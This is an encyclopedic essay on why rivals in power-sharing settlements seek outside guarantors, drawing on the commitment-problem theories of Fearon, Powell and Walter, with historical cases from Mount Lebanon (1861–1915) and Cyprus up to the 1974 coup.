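# Third-party guarantors of power-sharing settlements and their failures

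## Why rivals who share power look for an outside enforcer

A power-sharing settlement is an agreement that gives rival groups fixed or protected shares of government, so that none rules alone. The shares can be cabinet seats, vetoes, a quota of army officers, or a region that one group runs for itself. Such settlements are often made to end civil wars, but whoever comes to hold the presidency or the better army may later decide to take over the whole government. The parties therefore often look for a guarantor, an outside party that promises to act if someone breaks the settlement. Several great powers made such a promise over Mount Lebanon in 1861, and outsiders have acted as guarantors many times since, including in Cyprus, Sri Lanka and Northern Ireland.

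Rivals may need a guarantor even when both do better by sharing power than by fighting and so have a reason to keep the bargain. An influential explanation is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because at least one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

### How a bargain better than war can fail

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. Suppose two sides must divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if side A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the prize, then both sides prefer any share for A between p −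 cA and p + cB to war. Because the costs of war create a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, a quarrel, even a bitter one, does not explain why people fight over it.

Rivals fight partly because each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has reason to exaggerate. But Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that in long civil wars, the fighters usually have an accurate idea of each other's strength after a few years and still keep fighting. The commitment problem seems to be the better explanation for those wars.

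Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but would rather they both lived in peace than face a gunfight. They therefore have reason to agree to leave each other alone, but without an effective sheriff neither can trust the agreement. Meeting repeatedly does not help them, because tit-for-tat requires the person who was cheated to retaliate in the next round, and a man shot in the back cannot.

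The problem is worse when one side expects to become stronger. Suppose A and B have $100 to divide each year for four years, and the winner of a war takes all the money not yet divided. The odds are even in year one, but from year two onward A would win nine times in ten. A war in year one is worth $180 to each side (half of $400, less the $20 cost of fighting), and an even split every year is worth $200 to each, so both prefer the split. But in year two A could expect $250 from fighting over the remaining $300, so it will not settle for less, whatever it promised earlier. That leaves B at most $50 for the last three years. Even if A gives B all of the first year's money, B ends up with at most $150. B therefore does better to fight in year one, and both sides lose a deal they preferred to war.

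War can break out here even though no one is greedy or mistaken, and even if B does not fear an attack. Fearon stresses that a declining side goes to war to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. Powell generalized this: bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what peace saves. Here, what A can expect from fighting rises by $70, from $180 to $250, while peace saves only the $40 that war would cost the two sides together. A smaller or slower shift would have left room for a deal.

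Powell argues that rivals who cannot divide a prize, such as a presidency, could still avoid a destructive war by holding a lottery with the same odds. The obstacle is that the loser would still have an army and could refuse to accept the result. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, where arbitration is better than going to court only if the ruling binds the losing party. He therefore rejects, even in principle, the objection that the real trouble is the indivisible prize. Fearon accepted that indivisibility could cause war in principle but doubted that it mattered much in practice.

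Powell's condition covers groups inside a country as well as states. It requires only that the rivals cannot commit to future shares, that each can use force to lock in a share now, that using force wastes some of what they are dividing, and that their relative strength shifts over time. A country coming out of civil war meets all four requirements, and the peace terms themselves usually make the shift in strength worse.

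### Why disarming makes it worse inside one state

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, asked why civil wars end in negotiated settlements so much less often than wars between states. Her answer depends on what happens to the armies after a settlement. Two states that sign a peace treaty keep their own forces, and they can fortify the border, find allies, agree on a buffer zone, inspect each other's bases, and cut off trade if the other cheats. If one of them then suffers a surprise attack, it is in roughly the position it held before the treaty, perhaps with more supplies, so it can accept the risk of signing.

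Rivals who share one government cannot keep separate armies for good. They have to send soldiers home, give up territory and merge their remaining forces into a national army before the country has police or courts that both sides trust. Carrying out the treaty therefore takes away their means of enforcing it. A group that complies can end up much worse off than if it had kept fighting, and its leaders know this when they negotiate.

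Walter argues that rivals who disarm in small, matching steps still end up disarmed. At some point a group can no longer defend itself alone, and an opponent who means to cheat need only wait until then. Making the plan nearly safe does not help much, because a 95 percent chance of success is less reassuring to people who expect to die if the plan fails than it is to a diplomat. New institutions also do little to reassure them, since former rebels and former officials staff them and nobody has seen them work.

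*Designing Transitions from Civil War* (Walter 1999) describes the result as a security dilemma in reverse. In the ordinary security dilemma, one side buys weapons for its own defence and frightens the other into buying more. During disarmament, a group feels more vulnerable the fewer arms it has left, and it more readily suspects cheating when a convoy is late or a crate of rifles is missing. It then slows its own disarmament, which alarms the other side. Gestures of good faith do not break this cycle, because a group that disarms first puts itself at the other's mercy, and a group that plans to cheat can also make any gesture small enough to be safe.

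A more cynical reading of failed settlements is that leaders never meant to keep them. They negotiate to gain time, to calm a tired public, or because a foreign backer insists. Walter grants that this happens, but argues that it does not explain the many settlements that collapsed after both sides had agreed terms and signed them, since breaking a public promise brings penalties of its own. The reply is fair, but it does not settle individual cases. A leader who signs in bad faith can behave much like one who signs in good faith and later becomes afraid, and the records rarely show which of these happened.

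The parties worry about surviving disarmament, but also about sharing a government afterwards, because whoever wins the first election may rewrite the rules so that there is no second one. Walter's 1999 article rightly treats this fear separately, since an outsider can supervise disarmament perfectly without securing the political terms after it leaves. This fear leads rivals to ask for fixed shares of power, such as a set number of ministries whatever the voters decide, a national army drawn half from each side, or continued control of their home region. These arrangements give each group something to fall back on, but they also tend to produce governments that can hardly make decisions. Former enemies may not mind this at first, since a paralysed government cannot be turned against them.

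### Guarantors and other outsiders

People often use the word "guarantor" for several kinds of outsider involved in a settlement. A mediator helps rivals reach a settlement by carrying messages, drafting terms and sometimes putting pressure on the parties, but it need not promise to enforce anything. A peacekeeping force is a group of outside troops or police who monitor or protect a settlement, usually with the parties' consent. Its soldiers may have orders to observe and report, but no authority to fight anyone who breaks the terms. A patron supports one of the parties with money, arms or troops, and makes its promise to that party. A guarantor promises to uphold the settlement itself, so in principle its promise is to every party that signed.

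One state can fill several of these roles at once or move from one to another. A mediator may end up guaranteeing the deal it brokered, and a guarantor may send peacekeepers to keep watch. The distinction still matters because each role gives the parties something different. A mediator can find a split of the $100 that both prefer to war, but it cannot stop A from taking more in year two.

In Walter's account, a guarantor changes what each side can gain by cheating. It can check that both sides are disarming, warn of a surprise attack, protect soldiers while they hand in their weapons, and enter the fight if one side goes back to war. If these measures make cheating less rewarding than complying, each side's promise becomes believable because keeping it is now in that side's interest. Walter acknowledges that a guarantee cannot end a war when the fighters expect more from fighting on than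 from any settlement.

### What makes the guarantor's promise believable

Outsiders can break their promises too, including a promise to enforce a settlement. Walter therefore sets at least three conditions for a guarantee to be credible to the parties.

The outsider must have a self-interest in upholding the settlement. This can come from old colonial ties, alliances, investments or a strategic position. Goodwill alone is a poor basis because it may fade soon after difficulties begin.

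The outsider must also be willing to use force, and have enough of it to punish whichever side breaks the terms. If it could defeat the rebels but couldn't defeat the government's army, or would never fight it, then it guarantees the settlement only against the rebels. Scholars have long argued about whether an outsider with strong ties to the country can be even-handed in this sense.

Finally, the outsider must show its resolve by taking on a real burden. Troops already in the country are harder to fake than a signed declaration, particularly if they are numerous enough to act without reinforcement or are stationed where an attacker would have to run into them, at assembly areas, borders or arms depots. Advance approval from the government at home also helps, because it removes one possible obstacle to keeping the promise.

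To test the theory against actual wars, Walter sorted guarantees by strength. A weak guarantee was a public promise to intervene, made during the negotiations by the guarantor's leader or a direct envoy. A moderate one required at least 500 soldiers in place before the parties began to carry out the treaty. Those soldiers mattered because pulling them out early would embarrass the guarantor and damage its standing with its other allies, even though 500 soldiers could not stop a determined offensive. A strong guarantee meant at least 10,000 troops. Walter concedes that when an outsider sends that many, it becomes hard to tell whether the parties reached the settlement themselves or the outsider imposed it.

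### A worked example

Suppose two groups, Red and Blue, share power, and this arrangement is worth 5 a year to Red. If Red seizes the whole government and goes unpunished, it receives 9. If the guarantor punishes the seizure, Red receives 1.

Let q be Red's estimate of the chance of punishment. Seizing power is then worth 9 × (1 − q) + 1 × q, or 9 − 8q. When q is one half, this equals 5, the same as sharing. So Red keeps the settlement only if it thinks punishment is more likely than not.

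Power may later shift toward Red because its population grows, it finds oil, or a foreign friend rearms it. If this raises the value of an unpunished seizure to 13, sharing is still worth 5 because the settlement fixed the shares. Seizing is now worth 13 − 12q, so Red holds back only if it thinks the chance of punishment is greater than 2 in 3. A guarantor that Red considers 60 percent likely to act would have deterred it before the shift but no longer does, even though the guarantor's promise is the same.

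A harsher penalty can make up the difference. If a punished seizer got −3 instead of 1, the line would return to 1 in 2 even with the larger prize. Renegotiation can also help, since raising Red's share above 5 would lower the temptation to seize. But Blue would have to agree, and may reasonably wonder whether Red would keep asking for more.

If Blue suspects that Red thinks punishment is too unlikely to deter cheating, Blue has a reason to hide its rifles or strike first, even if the suspicion is wrong. For a guarantee to work, each party must believe in it and believe that the other does too.

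The value of q, so far taken as given, depends on the guarantor's own decision. The guarantor acts only if upholding the deal is worth more to it than what it would lose by acting. If the settlement is worth 4 to the guarantor, it will carry out a punitive operation that involves a loss of 3, but not one that involves a loss of 6. The parties can only guess at the settlement's worth to the guarantor and the loss from acting, and q is the result of that guess.

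Each of Walter's conditions changes this second calculation. Self-interest raises the 4, the settlement's value to the guarantor. Ample force reduces the losses from acting and makes punishment more likely to succeed. A visible commitment means that the guarantor also loses by doing nothing. Suppose it has soldiers on the spot and a president's promise on record, so that backing down would lose it 3 in credibility. Standing aside now leaves it at −3, while acting loses it 6 but preserves a settlement worth 4, leaving it at −2, so it acts. But the commitment can also discourage action, because soldiers on the spot can be killed, and a guarantor that is losing soldiers may quickly revise its estimate of the losses from acting.

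A shift in power toward Red weakens the settlement in two ways. Red becomes more tempted to seize power, so the chance of punishment needed to stop it rises from 1 in 2 to 2 in 3. Red also becomes harder to punish, so the guarantor is less likely to act.

### Three ways to fail, and the enforcer's own promise

A guarantee can fail because the guarantor withdraws its soldiers, or because it remains a signatory to the treaty but is no longer willing to enforce it. In either case, q falls to zero. If this happens after the parties have disarmed, they may be worse off than if nobody had promised them anything, since they gave up their weapons because they relied on the promise.

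The guarantor may also take a side and punish only one of the parties. For the party it favours, q is close to zero and a seizure yields the full 9. The other group faces near-certain punishment if it breaches the settlement and has no protection against breaches by others. That group sees the guarantor as its enemy's patron, and its sensible response is to rearm or find a patron too.

An outside guarantor can also fail by taking over. A power strong enough to punish either party is usually strong enough to rule both, and it may prefer ruling to enforcing the settlement. Each group's share of government then depends on what the guarantor will allow rather than on its rights under the settlement. The fighting may well stop, which makes the failure easy to miss from abroad.

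In all three cases the guarantor made a promise that suited it at the time and later stopped suiting it. The guarantor therefore has the same commitment problem as the rivals who share power. Adding a second guarantor to oversee the first doesn't solve this, because someone would have to enforce the second one's promise as well.

Walter raises the question herself, and her three conditions try to answer it without adding another enforcer. The regress stops if the guarantor keeps its word because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The guarantee would then be self-enforcing, meaning that it needs no outside party to uphold it, but only for as long as the guarantor's interests stay the same. The parties can see what the guarantor wants on the day of signing, but they need to know what it will want in ten years, after an election or two and perhaps a war somewhere else. They can't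 learn that from the number of troops it has on the ground today, however large.

Rivals can reduce their dependence on a guarantor's promise. Several guarantors can share the task and monitor one another, provided they do not each back a different side. The parties can also ask for less, and for a shorter time. Walter says that a guarantor may do enough if it keeps every group alive until the country has a new government and a new army, by which point the divided ministries, the mixed officer corps and the home regions might sustain the settlement without help. The rivals would then rely on an outsider for less time, but they would still have nobody else to rely on during the months of disarmament.

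## Mount Lebanon, 1861–1915: a guarantee by several great powers

Mount Lebanon, the range behind Beirut, belonged to the Ottoman Empire in the nineteenth century. Its two strongest communities were the Maronites, Catholic Christians with their own patriarch, and the Druze, a smaller community whose religion grew out of Islam. After a war between them in 1860, the Ottoman government and five European powers signed a power-sharing settlement. It lasted until 1915, even though several of these powers had a client community there and might have been expected to wreck the settlement by backing different sides.

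### The partition that failed

Local princes had long governed Mount Lebanon under Ottoman authority. The last strong prince left in 1840 with an Egyptian army he had served, and by 1841 Maronites and Druze were fighting. *The Long Peace* (Akarli 1993), a history based largely on the Ottoman archives, traces much of the quarrel to land. Druze lords had returned from exile to reclaim estates that Christian cultivators now regarded as their own. The Maronite Church asked France to help restore a Christian prince, and the Druze asked Britain to prevent it. Austria responded by courting the Greek Catholics, and Russia by courting the Greek Orthodox.

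In 1842 the ambassadors of France, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia met the Ottoman foreign minister. They could agree only that the two sides' demands were irreconcilable, so they split the Mountain along the road from Beirut to Zahla, with a Maronite district governor to the north and a Druze one to the south. But many Christians in the south lived under Druze lords. About two and a half years later the Ottoman government sent the five powers a note (translated in HEMED's *Note from the Sublime Porte to the five Powers’ envoys*, 2021) assuring them that the two governors ruled to everyone's advantage and that order was improving daily. Fighting broke out again in 1845. The Ottomans then gave each governor a council drawn from the six main religious communities, but neither the governors nor the councils could control the landlords or the Church.

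In 1858–59 Maronite peasants in the north drove out their Maronite lords, which encouraged villagers further south to resist theirs. Most lords in the mixed districts were Druze, so the revolt against landlords there became a war between communities. In 1860 Druze fighters overran Christian villages and towns, and Ottoman troops several times failed to stop them. Akarli puts the Christian dead at about 15,000, while Osborne, in *A commission of western powers meets in Beirut, Lebanon over recent massacres*, gives perhaps 11,000. Mobs then attacked the Christian quarters of Damascus.

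The sultan sent his foreign minister, Fuad Pasha, to restore order and deny the Europeans a reason to intervene. Fuad punished Ottoman officers and officials severely and imprisoned many Druze leaders. France landed a large force at Beirut anyway and Britain sent a fleet, but the French troops left in June 1861, according to the encyclopedia entry *Beyoglu Protocol*. *Tanzimat Era Ottoman Administration in Mount Lebanon (1840-1868)* (Topaloğlu, 2014) credits Fuad's effective measures with keeping the expedition from becoming an occupation. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the French presence had also made the other powers suspicious.

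### What the powers signed

Commissioners from the five powers began meeting in Beirut in October 1860, with Fuad presiding. They gave up on partition and decided to treat the Mountain as one unit, excluding the city of Beirut. On 9 June 1861 the ambassadors and the Ottoman government signed a protocol approving a basic law for the Mountain, the Règlement Organique. The sultan also issued the law as his own decree, which, under the text in *Règlement Organique (Mount Lebanon)*, was to be officially communicated to the five powers. The sultan remained sovereign, but he could not change the law alone without breaking an international agreement.

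A Christian governor headed the Mountain's government. The Ottoman government chose him, and he answered to it. The signatories had argued over whether he could come from the Mountain. According to an explanation given to the British House of Commons four days after the signing and recorded in Hansard, every commissioner except the French one had wanted to bar natives, but the ambassadors arrived with conflicting instructions and, on a Prussian proposal, left the point open. In practice, every governor was an outsider. The first, Davud Pasha, received a three-year term, after which the signatories met again and revised the law.

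The 1861 law gave six communities two seats each on the governor's council. The 1864 revision gave the Maronites four of the twelve seats, the Druze three, the Greek Orthodox two, and the Greek Catholics, Shiites and Sunnis one each. Maronites thus held a third of the seats but made up 57.5 percent of the adult male population in a count from the late 1860s, while the Druze held a quarter and made up 12.5 percent. The election method partly offset this imbalance, because village headmen of every community voted for all the councillors from their district. Where most headmen were Maronite, a Druze or Sunni candidate needed Maronite votes. Davud also created the post of deputy chairman, which always went to a Maronite.

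The council could veto any rise in taxes above 3.5 million piasters a year, and the Ottoman treasury had to cover any shortfall in funds for ordinary administration. The governor had to consult the council before calling in regular Ottoman troops. For everyday policing he had a local gendarmerie of Lebanese recruits. In the early 1900s, about a quarter of its rank and file were Druze and a little over half were Maronite.

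After June 1861 the powers kept no soldiers in Mount Lebanon, so by Walter's measure their guarantee was weak at best. They had consuls in Beirut, who received complaints and reported what they saw, and ambassadors in Istanbul, whose agreement the Ottomans needed to appoint each new governor. But France had already landed an army once, and Akarli finds that Ottoman statesmen worried constantly that serious disorder would bring foreign troops back. This fear gave them a strong reason to make the settlement work.

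### Karam's revolt

The first serious challenge came from Yusuf Karam, a Maronite notable who had run the northern districts as interim governor in 1860–61. Northerners resented Davud's taxes and his attempts to centralise authority. Davud offered Karam command of the security forces and then a district to govern, and Karam refused both. He apparently believed that if Davud failed, France would support a native governor, and the Maronite patriarch seems to have encouraged him. But once the protests turned into open defiance, the powers' representatives in Beirut made clear that they backed Davud. Karam agreed to leave for Istanbul with Fuad in November 1861, and the Ottomans kept him on the government payroll elsewhere in the empire.

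When the signatories extended Davud's term in 1864, Karam returned secretly and gathered armed bands. The Ottoman government told Davud to negotiate first and, if force became unavoidable, to use it without giving anyone at home or abroad cause for complaint. Regular troops moved in, avoided battle where they could, and by March 1866 held most of the strategic places in the north. The government then declared an amnesty. Karam sailed into exile on a French warship, with an Ottoman allowance of 5,000 piasters a month. The allowance stopped in 1877 because of what he published against the regime.

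France gave Karam a way out but would not fight for him. It had just signed the Règlement, and backing a rebellion against it would have set France against the other signatories. The Ottomans also avoided the harsh reprisals that might have forced France to act. However, the revolt was a fairly easy test of the guarantee, because Karam failed to raise a mass following even among the Maronites of the north. It does not show what France would have done about a popular Maronite rising.

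### Bargaining over the governors

Neither the Ottomans nor any single power could impose a governor. In 1868 Fuad, by then grand vizier (the sultan's chief minister), cleared his candidate with the ambassadors. He wanted the governor to look like an ordinary Ottoman official, so he tried to avoid signing a joint protocol, but he had to sign one. In 1873 the French ambassador considered blocking Rüstem Pasha, but found no better candidate and consented.

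Rüstem tried to keep the Maronite bishops out of government, and France opposed his reappointment in 1883. Sultan Abdulhamid II failed to keep him in office but vetoed several possible successors before accepting Vasa Pasha, who was also acceptable to the powers. In 1902 France pressed for Yusuf Kusa, the son of an earlier governor, but the sultan got another man appointed. When that man died in 1907, all six powers (Italy had joined in 1873) supported Kusa, and the Ottomans completed his appointment in eleven days. The sultan could resist France when the other powers were indifferent or divided, but not when they all agreed.

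### Why rival patrons held one another back

France came to behave more like a patron of the Maronites than a guarantor of the settlement. Akarli, drawing on John Spagnolo's study of French documents, describes a change in French policy from about 1879. French officials feared that Britain would gain Syria and Egypt if the empire broke up, and they began to put France's alliance with the Maronite Church ahead of the success of the Règlement. A French consul opposed a new road through the Maronite north because it might draw the inhabitants closer to their Ottoman surroundings. Vasa became convinced that the French wanted the whole regime to fail.

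The settlement survived French ambitions because France could not easily act on them. A French move into the Mountain would have alarmed Britain and might have started a partition of the empire in which France's rivals also took territory. The Ottomans exploited these rivalries. They also encouraged French investment elsewhere in the empire, so that France would lose money if the state collapsed. In 1887, the consul in Beirut turned a disputed council election into a diplomatic quarrel. The French ambassador in Istanbul, who cared about French interests across the empire, favoured good relations and helped end the quarrel.

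The guarantee also restrained the Ottomans. In 1877 Russia, one of the guarantors, went to war with the empire, and clashes broke out between Druze and Maronites. Rüstem brought in regular troops from Damascus and worked to reconcile the two sides, and the grand vizier urged him to prevent anything that might give foreign powers a pretext to intervene. The other guarantors were still at peace with the empire, so the Ottomans had something to lose if the settlement failed.

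The same interests made the guarantors reluctant to let the settlement develop into self-government. Around 1910 councillors demanded a say in all important decisions, and the consuls sided with the governor against them. A stronger council might have obstructed commercial agreements that benefited the powers, especially France. In 1912 the signatories gave councillors better protection against dismissal and opened two local ports to international shipping, but the customs revenue still went to the body that collected the empire's foreign debts.

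### War among the guarantors

In late 1914 the Ottoman Empire entered the First World War on the side of Germany and Austria-Hungary, against Britain, France and Russia. The guarantors could no longer act together. Three of them were already fighting the empire, so breaking the Règlement would not bring on a war with them. The Ottomans also had less reason to fear a French landing as a penalty for misrule, since France might land troops however they governed Mount Lebanon.

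The Ottoman authorities placed Mount Lebanon under martial rule, which left its people with no foreign consulate to appeal to. The last governor, Ohannes Pasha, did not want to be part of such a regime and resigned in May 1915. The government then abolished the protocols and decrees that had protected the Mountain's status, and the military authorities hanged Lebanese and Syrian leaders in Beirut. A coup in 1913 had brought to power ministers with little patience for local privileges, so they probably already wanted to end the arrangement before the war began. The war removed the outside powers that could have punished them for doing so.

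### Did outside protection harden the divisions?

Akarli calls these decades the longest span of internal peace in modern Lebanese history. Later outsiders did worse. The multinational force that landed in Beirut in 1982 left after taking losses, and Syria, which guaranteed the 1989 settlement, came to rule the country. Akarli also argues that the Lebanese learned to govern together. When a governor died in 1892, the council was supposed to run the Mountain, but its members split largely along religious lines and quarrelled for two months. Twenty years later, the council governed smoothly for six months between governors.

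The historian Ussama Makdisi takes a darker view of the century in *The Culture of Sectarianism* (2000). He argues that sectarian politics on the Mountain was a modern creation, and that European intervention and Ottoman reform both contributed to it by treating religious communities as political units. Akarli's evidence supports much of this for the years before 1860. He writes that the consuls' rivalry helped harden sectarian divisions in the 1840s, and that the councils of 1845 made representation by religion a constitutional principle.

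After 1861 the inhabitants played a larger part in dividing posts by sect. The 1864 law reserved only certain posts by community, but local petitioners asked that every local official come from the dominant sect of his area. Governors agreed, and quotas spread through nearly the whole administration. Changing them risked unrest. Even after a new census in 1913–14, officials kept each village's share of the tax as set by the counts of the 1860s, because they feared upsetting the balance. The quotas gave each community a reason to accept the government, but they also made government jobs depend on religion. The same arrangement therefore produced both peace and sectarian politics, so Akarli and Makdisi can both be right.

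It is harder to say how much of the peace was due to the guarantee. The Druze had won the war of 1860 but then lost their leaders to prison and exile, which left them unable to start another. Ottoman officials also did most of the daily enforcement. The article *Amid Rebellion, Invasion and Revolution* criticises historians who emphasise European influence over the role of the centralising Ottoman state.

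Crete offers a rough comparison. In 1868 the Ottomans gave the island a basic law that resembled Mount Lebanon's, with guaranteed Christian representation, and the island's Christians rebelled again within ten years. Topaloğlu notes that they wanted union with Greece. The Maronites had a patron in France, but no neighbouring country tied to them by nationality or religion that they could hope to join.

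## Cyprus, 1960–1974: guarantors with rival clients and a right to act alone

Each community in Cyprus had a kin state, a state tied to it by nationality or religion. The Greek Cypriot majority looked to Greece, and the Turkish Cypriots, about 18 percent of the population, looked to Turkey. When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, Greece, Turkey and Britain signed a treaty guaranteeing its power-sharing constitution. The constitution broke down in December 1963, and the guarantors did not restore it. In 1974 Greece's military rulers organised a coup against the Cypriot president, and Turkey landed an army that has stayed in the north of the island since.

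### Why the kin states became guarantors

Nationalists in neither community had wanted an independent republic. Greek Cypriots wanted enosis, or union with Greece, and 96 percent of them voted for it in a 1950 plebiscite. Turkish Cypriot nationalists responded by demanding partition. Britain wanted to keep a military foothold near the Middle East. Michael argues in *The British role in creating Greek-Turkish Divisions in Colonial Cyprus* that British officials created the division between the communities so that they could hold on to the colony. His best evidence is that, before Britain held a conference with Greece and Turkey in 1955, the most senior official at the Foreign Office wrote that he would produce no British plan until a Greek-Turkish difference had come into the open. But Michael also records riots between the communities in 1897 and 1912, so British officials exploited and worsened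 an existing division rather than creating it.

The Greek and Turkish governments worked out the main terms of independence in Zurich in early 1959. Archbishop Makarios, the Greek Cypriot leader, first joined the talks at a conference in London that February. Makarios (1963) recalled in *Suggested Measures for Facilitating the Smooth Functioning of the State* that he had objected to several of the terms at the conference. He accepted them anyway and became the republic's first president.

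Alper Ali Riza, a British barrister, writes in the Cyprus Mail (2025) that the treaty's makers turned to Greece and Turkey because only they had enough influence over Cypriot nationalists to make them accept the republic. Riza compares the arrangement to a private-law guarantee, in which the guarantor ensures that a particular party performs its side of a contract. Greece would answer for the Greek Cypriots and Turkey for the Turkish Cypriots. This could work if each kin state wanted the settlement more than it wanted its own community to win, as the British and Irish governments later did in Northern Ireland, but the Greek and Turkish governments often shared their clients' aims.

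### Shares, vetoes and soldiers

The constitution provided for a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, each elected by his own community. Either could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Greek Cypriots held seven cabinet posts and Turkish Cypriots three. The House of Representatives and the civil service followed the same 70 to 30 ratio, while the planned army was to be split 60 to 40.

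Tax laws needed separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members of the House. Since 15 of the 50 members were Turkish Cypriot, eight of them could block a tax that the other 42 members supported. The Druze on Mount Lebanon had no such power to block a decision alone. According to the Greek Cypriot blog antifon (2011), the rule left the republic without any tax legislation for several months.

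A separate Treaty of Alliance allowed Greece to keep 950 soldiers on the island and Turkey 650. It also provided for a joint headquarters with the Cypriot army, but the three governments never set up the headquarters. Britain kept two military bases under its own sovereignty. By Walter's measure this was at least a moderate guarantee, since each guarantor had more than 500 soldiers in place from the start. But her measure does not account for whom the soldiers would fight, and neither community expected its kin state's contingent to fight against it.

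### What the guarantors promised

The *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960) has five articles. In Article I, Cyprus undertakes to maintain its independence, territorial integrity and security, and to respect its constitution. It also promises not to join any other state, in whole or in part, and prohibits any activity likely to promote union or partition. The article thus ruled out the main aim of nationalists in each community.

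In Article II of the Treaty of Guarantee, Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the republic's independence, territorial integrity and security. They also guaranteed the order created by the constitution's "Basic Articles", which included the power-sharing rules. Each promised to prohibit, so far as it could, activity aimed at union or partition. The guarantors therefore accepted duties governing their own conduct as well as powers over Cyprus.

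Article III protects the British bases. Article V deals with the treaty's entry into force and its registration at the United Nations.

After a breach, Article IV requires the three powers first to consult one another about "representations or measures" to ensure that Cyprus and the guarantors observe the treaty. If they cannot act together, each keeps a right to take "action" alone, with the "sole aim" of restoring the order the treaty set up.

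Article IV therefore requires the guarantors to consult one another but only permits them to act. A guarantor that consults the others and then does nothing has arguably complied, even though this does little to help a community under attack. The article also leaves each guarantor to judge for itself whether a breach has occurred and when consultation has failed. It does not define "action" or set a deadline for leaving once the action is over.

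On Mount Lebanon, France could not have moved in alone without breaking with the other signatories. In Cyprus, the treaty gave each guarantor a way to act without the others' agreement. This right was supposed to stop a guarantor from protecting its client by blocking enforcement, but it also gave a kin state a legal argument for intervening on its client's behalf.

### The guarantors let power-sharing collapse

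On 30 November 1963 Makarios sent the vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, thirteen proposed amendments to the constitution. They would have abolished the president's and vice-president's vetoes and the separate majorities in the House, merged the divided town councils, and reduced Turkish Cypriots' share of public jobs to match their share of the population. In return, the vice-president would have deputised for the president when he was away. Makarios argued that the existing rules conflicted with democratic principles and caused friction between the communities. He was right that the rules caused friction, but the amendments would have removed most of the protections against Turkish Cypriots being outvoted, which the three guarantors had promised to uphold.

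Britain's high commissioner, Arthur Clark, encouraged President Makarios to propose the amendments and, according to Nicolet's *British Policy Towards Cyprus, 1960–1974*, may even have helped to write some of them. Nicolet thinks Clark exceeded his authority, although British documents show that London had let him put his ideas discreetly to Makarios. Mallinson (2024) says the Foreign Office itself encouraged the amendments. On either account, one guarantor's representative was helping Makarios to revise the guaranteed constitution before the other guarantors had agreed to any change.

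Turkey rejected the proposals, and fighting broke out in Nicosia in late December. The guarantors consulted at first. In a letter published in *President Johnson and Prime Minister Inonu* (Johnson and Inonu 1966), the Turkish prime minister, İsmet İnönü, wrote that they set up a joint military administration under British command on 26 December. The British arranged a ceasefire and called a conference in London in January 1964, but no party would give way. This was the closest the guarantors came to the common action that Article IV called for, but it did not restore the constitution.

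Britain then looked for others to keep the peace. It had troops on its bases, but as Nicolet shows, the government decided it was neither able nor willing to do so alone. American officials wanted British troops to give Cyprus priority. State Department records in *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume XVI, Cyprus; Greece; Turkey* show that the secretary of state hesitated because Britain might also need those troops in East Africa. The two governments considered a NATO force and then a force drawn from friendly countries. Makarios refused the second plan and held out for the United Nations.

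On 4 March 1964 the Security Council authorised a UN peacekeeping force to prevent more fighting and help restore law and order and normal conditions. Britain supplied the largest contingent. The force operated with the consent of the Cypriot government, which Greek Cypriots by then ran alone. Turkish Cypriot ministers and officials had left their posts, by choice according to Greek Cypriots and under threat according to Turkish Cypriots. Many Turkish Cypriots had also moved into enclaves.

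İnönü complained that the UN had neither the authority nor the intention to restore the constitutional order. He was right about the authority, since the UN force could reduce the killing but had no orders to return Turkish Cypriots to the cabinet or restore their vetoes. By stabilising the situation, it also made it easier for the Greek Cypriots to govern without them.

### Johnson's letter

In June 1964 Turkey prepared to land troops. İnönü wrote that his government had felt the need to intervene four times since the end of 1963 and had held back earlier at Washington's request. On 5 June President Lyndon Johnson wrote to İnönü to stop the landing.

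Johnson began with the treaty, saying that a landing would aim at a form of partition, which the treaty excluded, and that the guarantors had not exhausted the possibilities of consultation. He then warned that a landing would lead to war with Greece, a NATO ally, and that the allies had not yet considered whether they would have to protect Turkey if the Soviet Union became involved. A 1947 agreement required American consent for Turkey to use American-supplied weapons, and Johnson said the United States would not give it. He also warned that a landing could set off the slaughter of tens of thousands of Turkish Cypriots before Turkish troops could protect them.

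İnönü postponed the operation but did not give up the right to carry it out. He replied to Johnson that Turkey had consulted for six months, while Greece had blocked joint action and publicly declared that the 1960 agreements were no longer in force. He said Turkey would act only to restore the constitutional order and would invite Greece and Britain to join it. He also asked why Johnson had not reminded Greece of its own duty to respect treaties.

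Johnson's letter probably prevented a war between two NATO members. A month later, the State Department's *Memorandum for NSC Meeting* (1964) still put the chances of avoiding one at possibly less than 50 percent. But the only guarantor prepared to fight for the Turkish Cypriots' share of government had backed down, and Greek Cypriots had seen it do so. In terms of the Red and Blue example, Johnson had greatly increased the guarantor's loss from acting, so the seizure of the government went unpunished.

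The other guarantors were not committed to the settlement either. Britain had promised to prohibit activity in favour of union, but Nicolet cites British papers in which Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home concluded in late May 1964 that Britain should prefer enosis, with some compensation for Turkey. British officials kept this preference secret because they feared the Turkish reaction. That summer the American mediator Dean Acheson worked on several schemes for enosis, some of which involved a Greek overthrow of Makarios. Britain approved one such scheme but opposed a later version that risked losing Turkey as an ally.

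Turkey again threatened to invade in 1967. The American envoy Cyrus Vance talked both governments out of war, and Greece withdrew a division that it had built up on the island, far beyond its allowance of 950 men. The threat led to this withdrawal but did not bring back power-sharing. From 1968 the two communities negotiated over a new constitution but did not agree on one.

### Coup, landing and a second offensive

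A harder-line officer, Dimitrios Ioannidis, took control of Greece's military government in November 1973. On 15 July 1974 his government overthrew Makarios, who escaped from the island with British help. Nicos Sampson became president. Greece, a guarantor of the treaty, had flagrantly breached it. The plotters may have wanted only part of the island for Greece. Kareklas (2022), in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, quotes the Greek Cypriot politician Glafkos Clerides, who wrote that they hoped to negotiate a division with Turkey in which most of Cyprus would join Greece.

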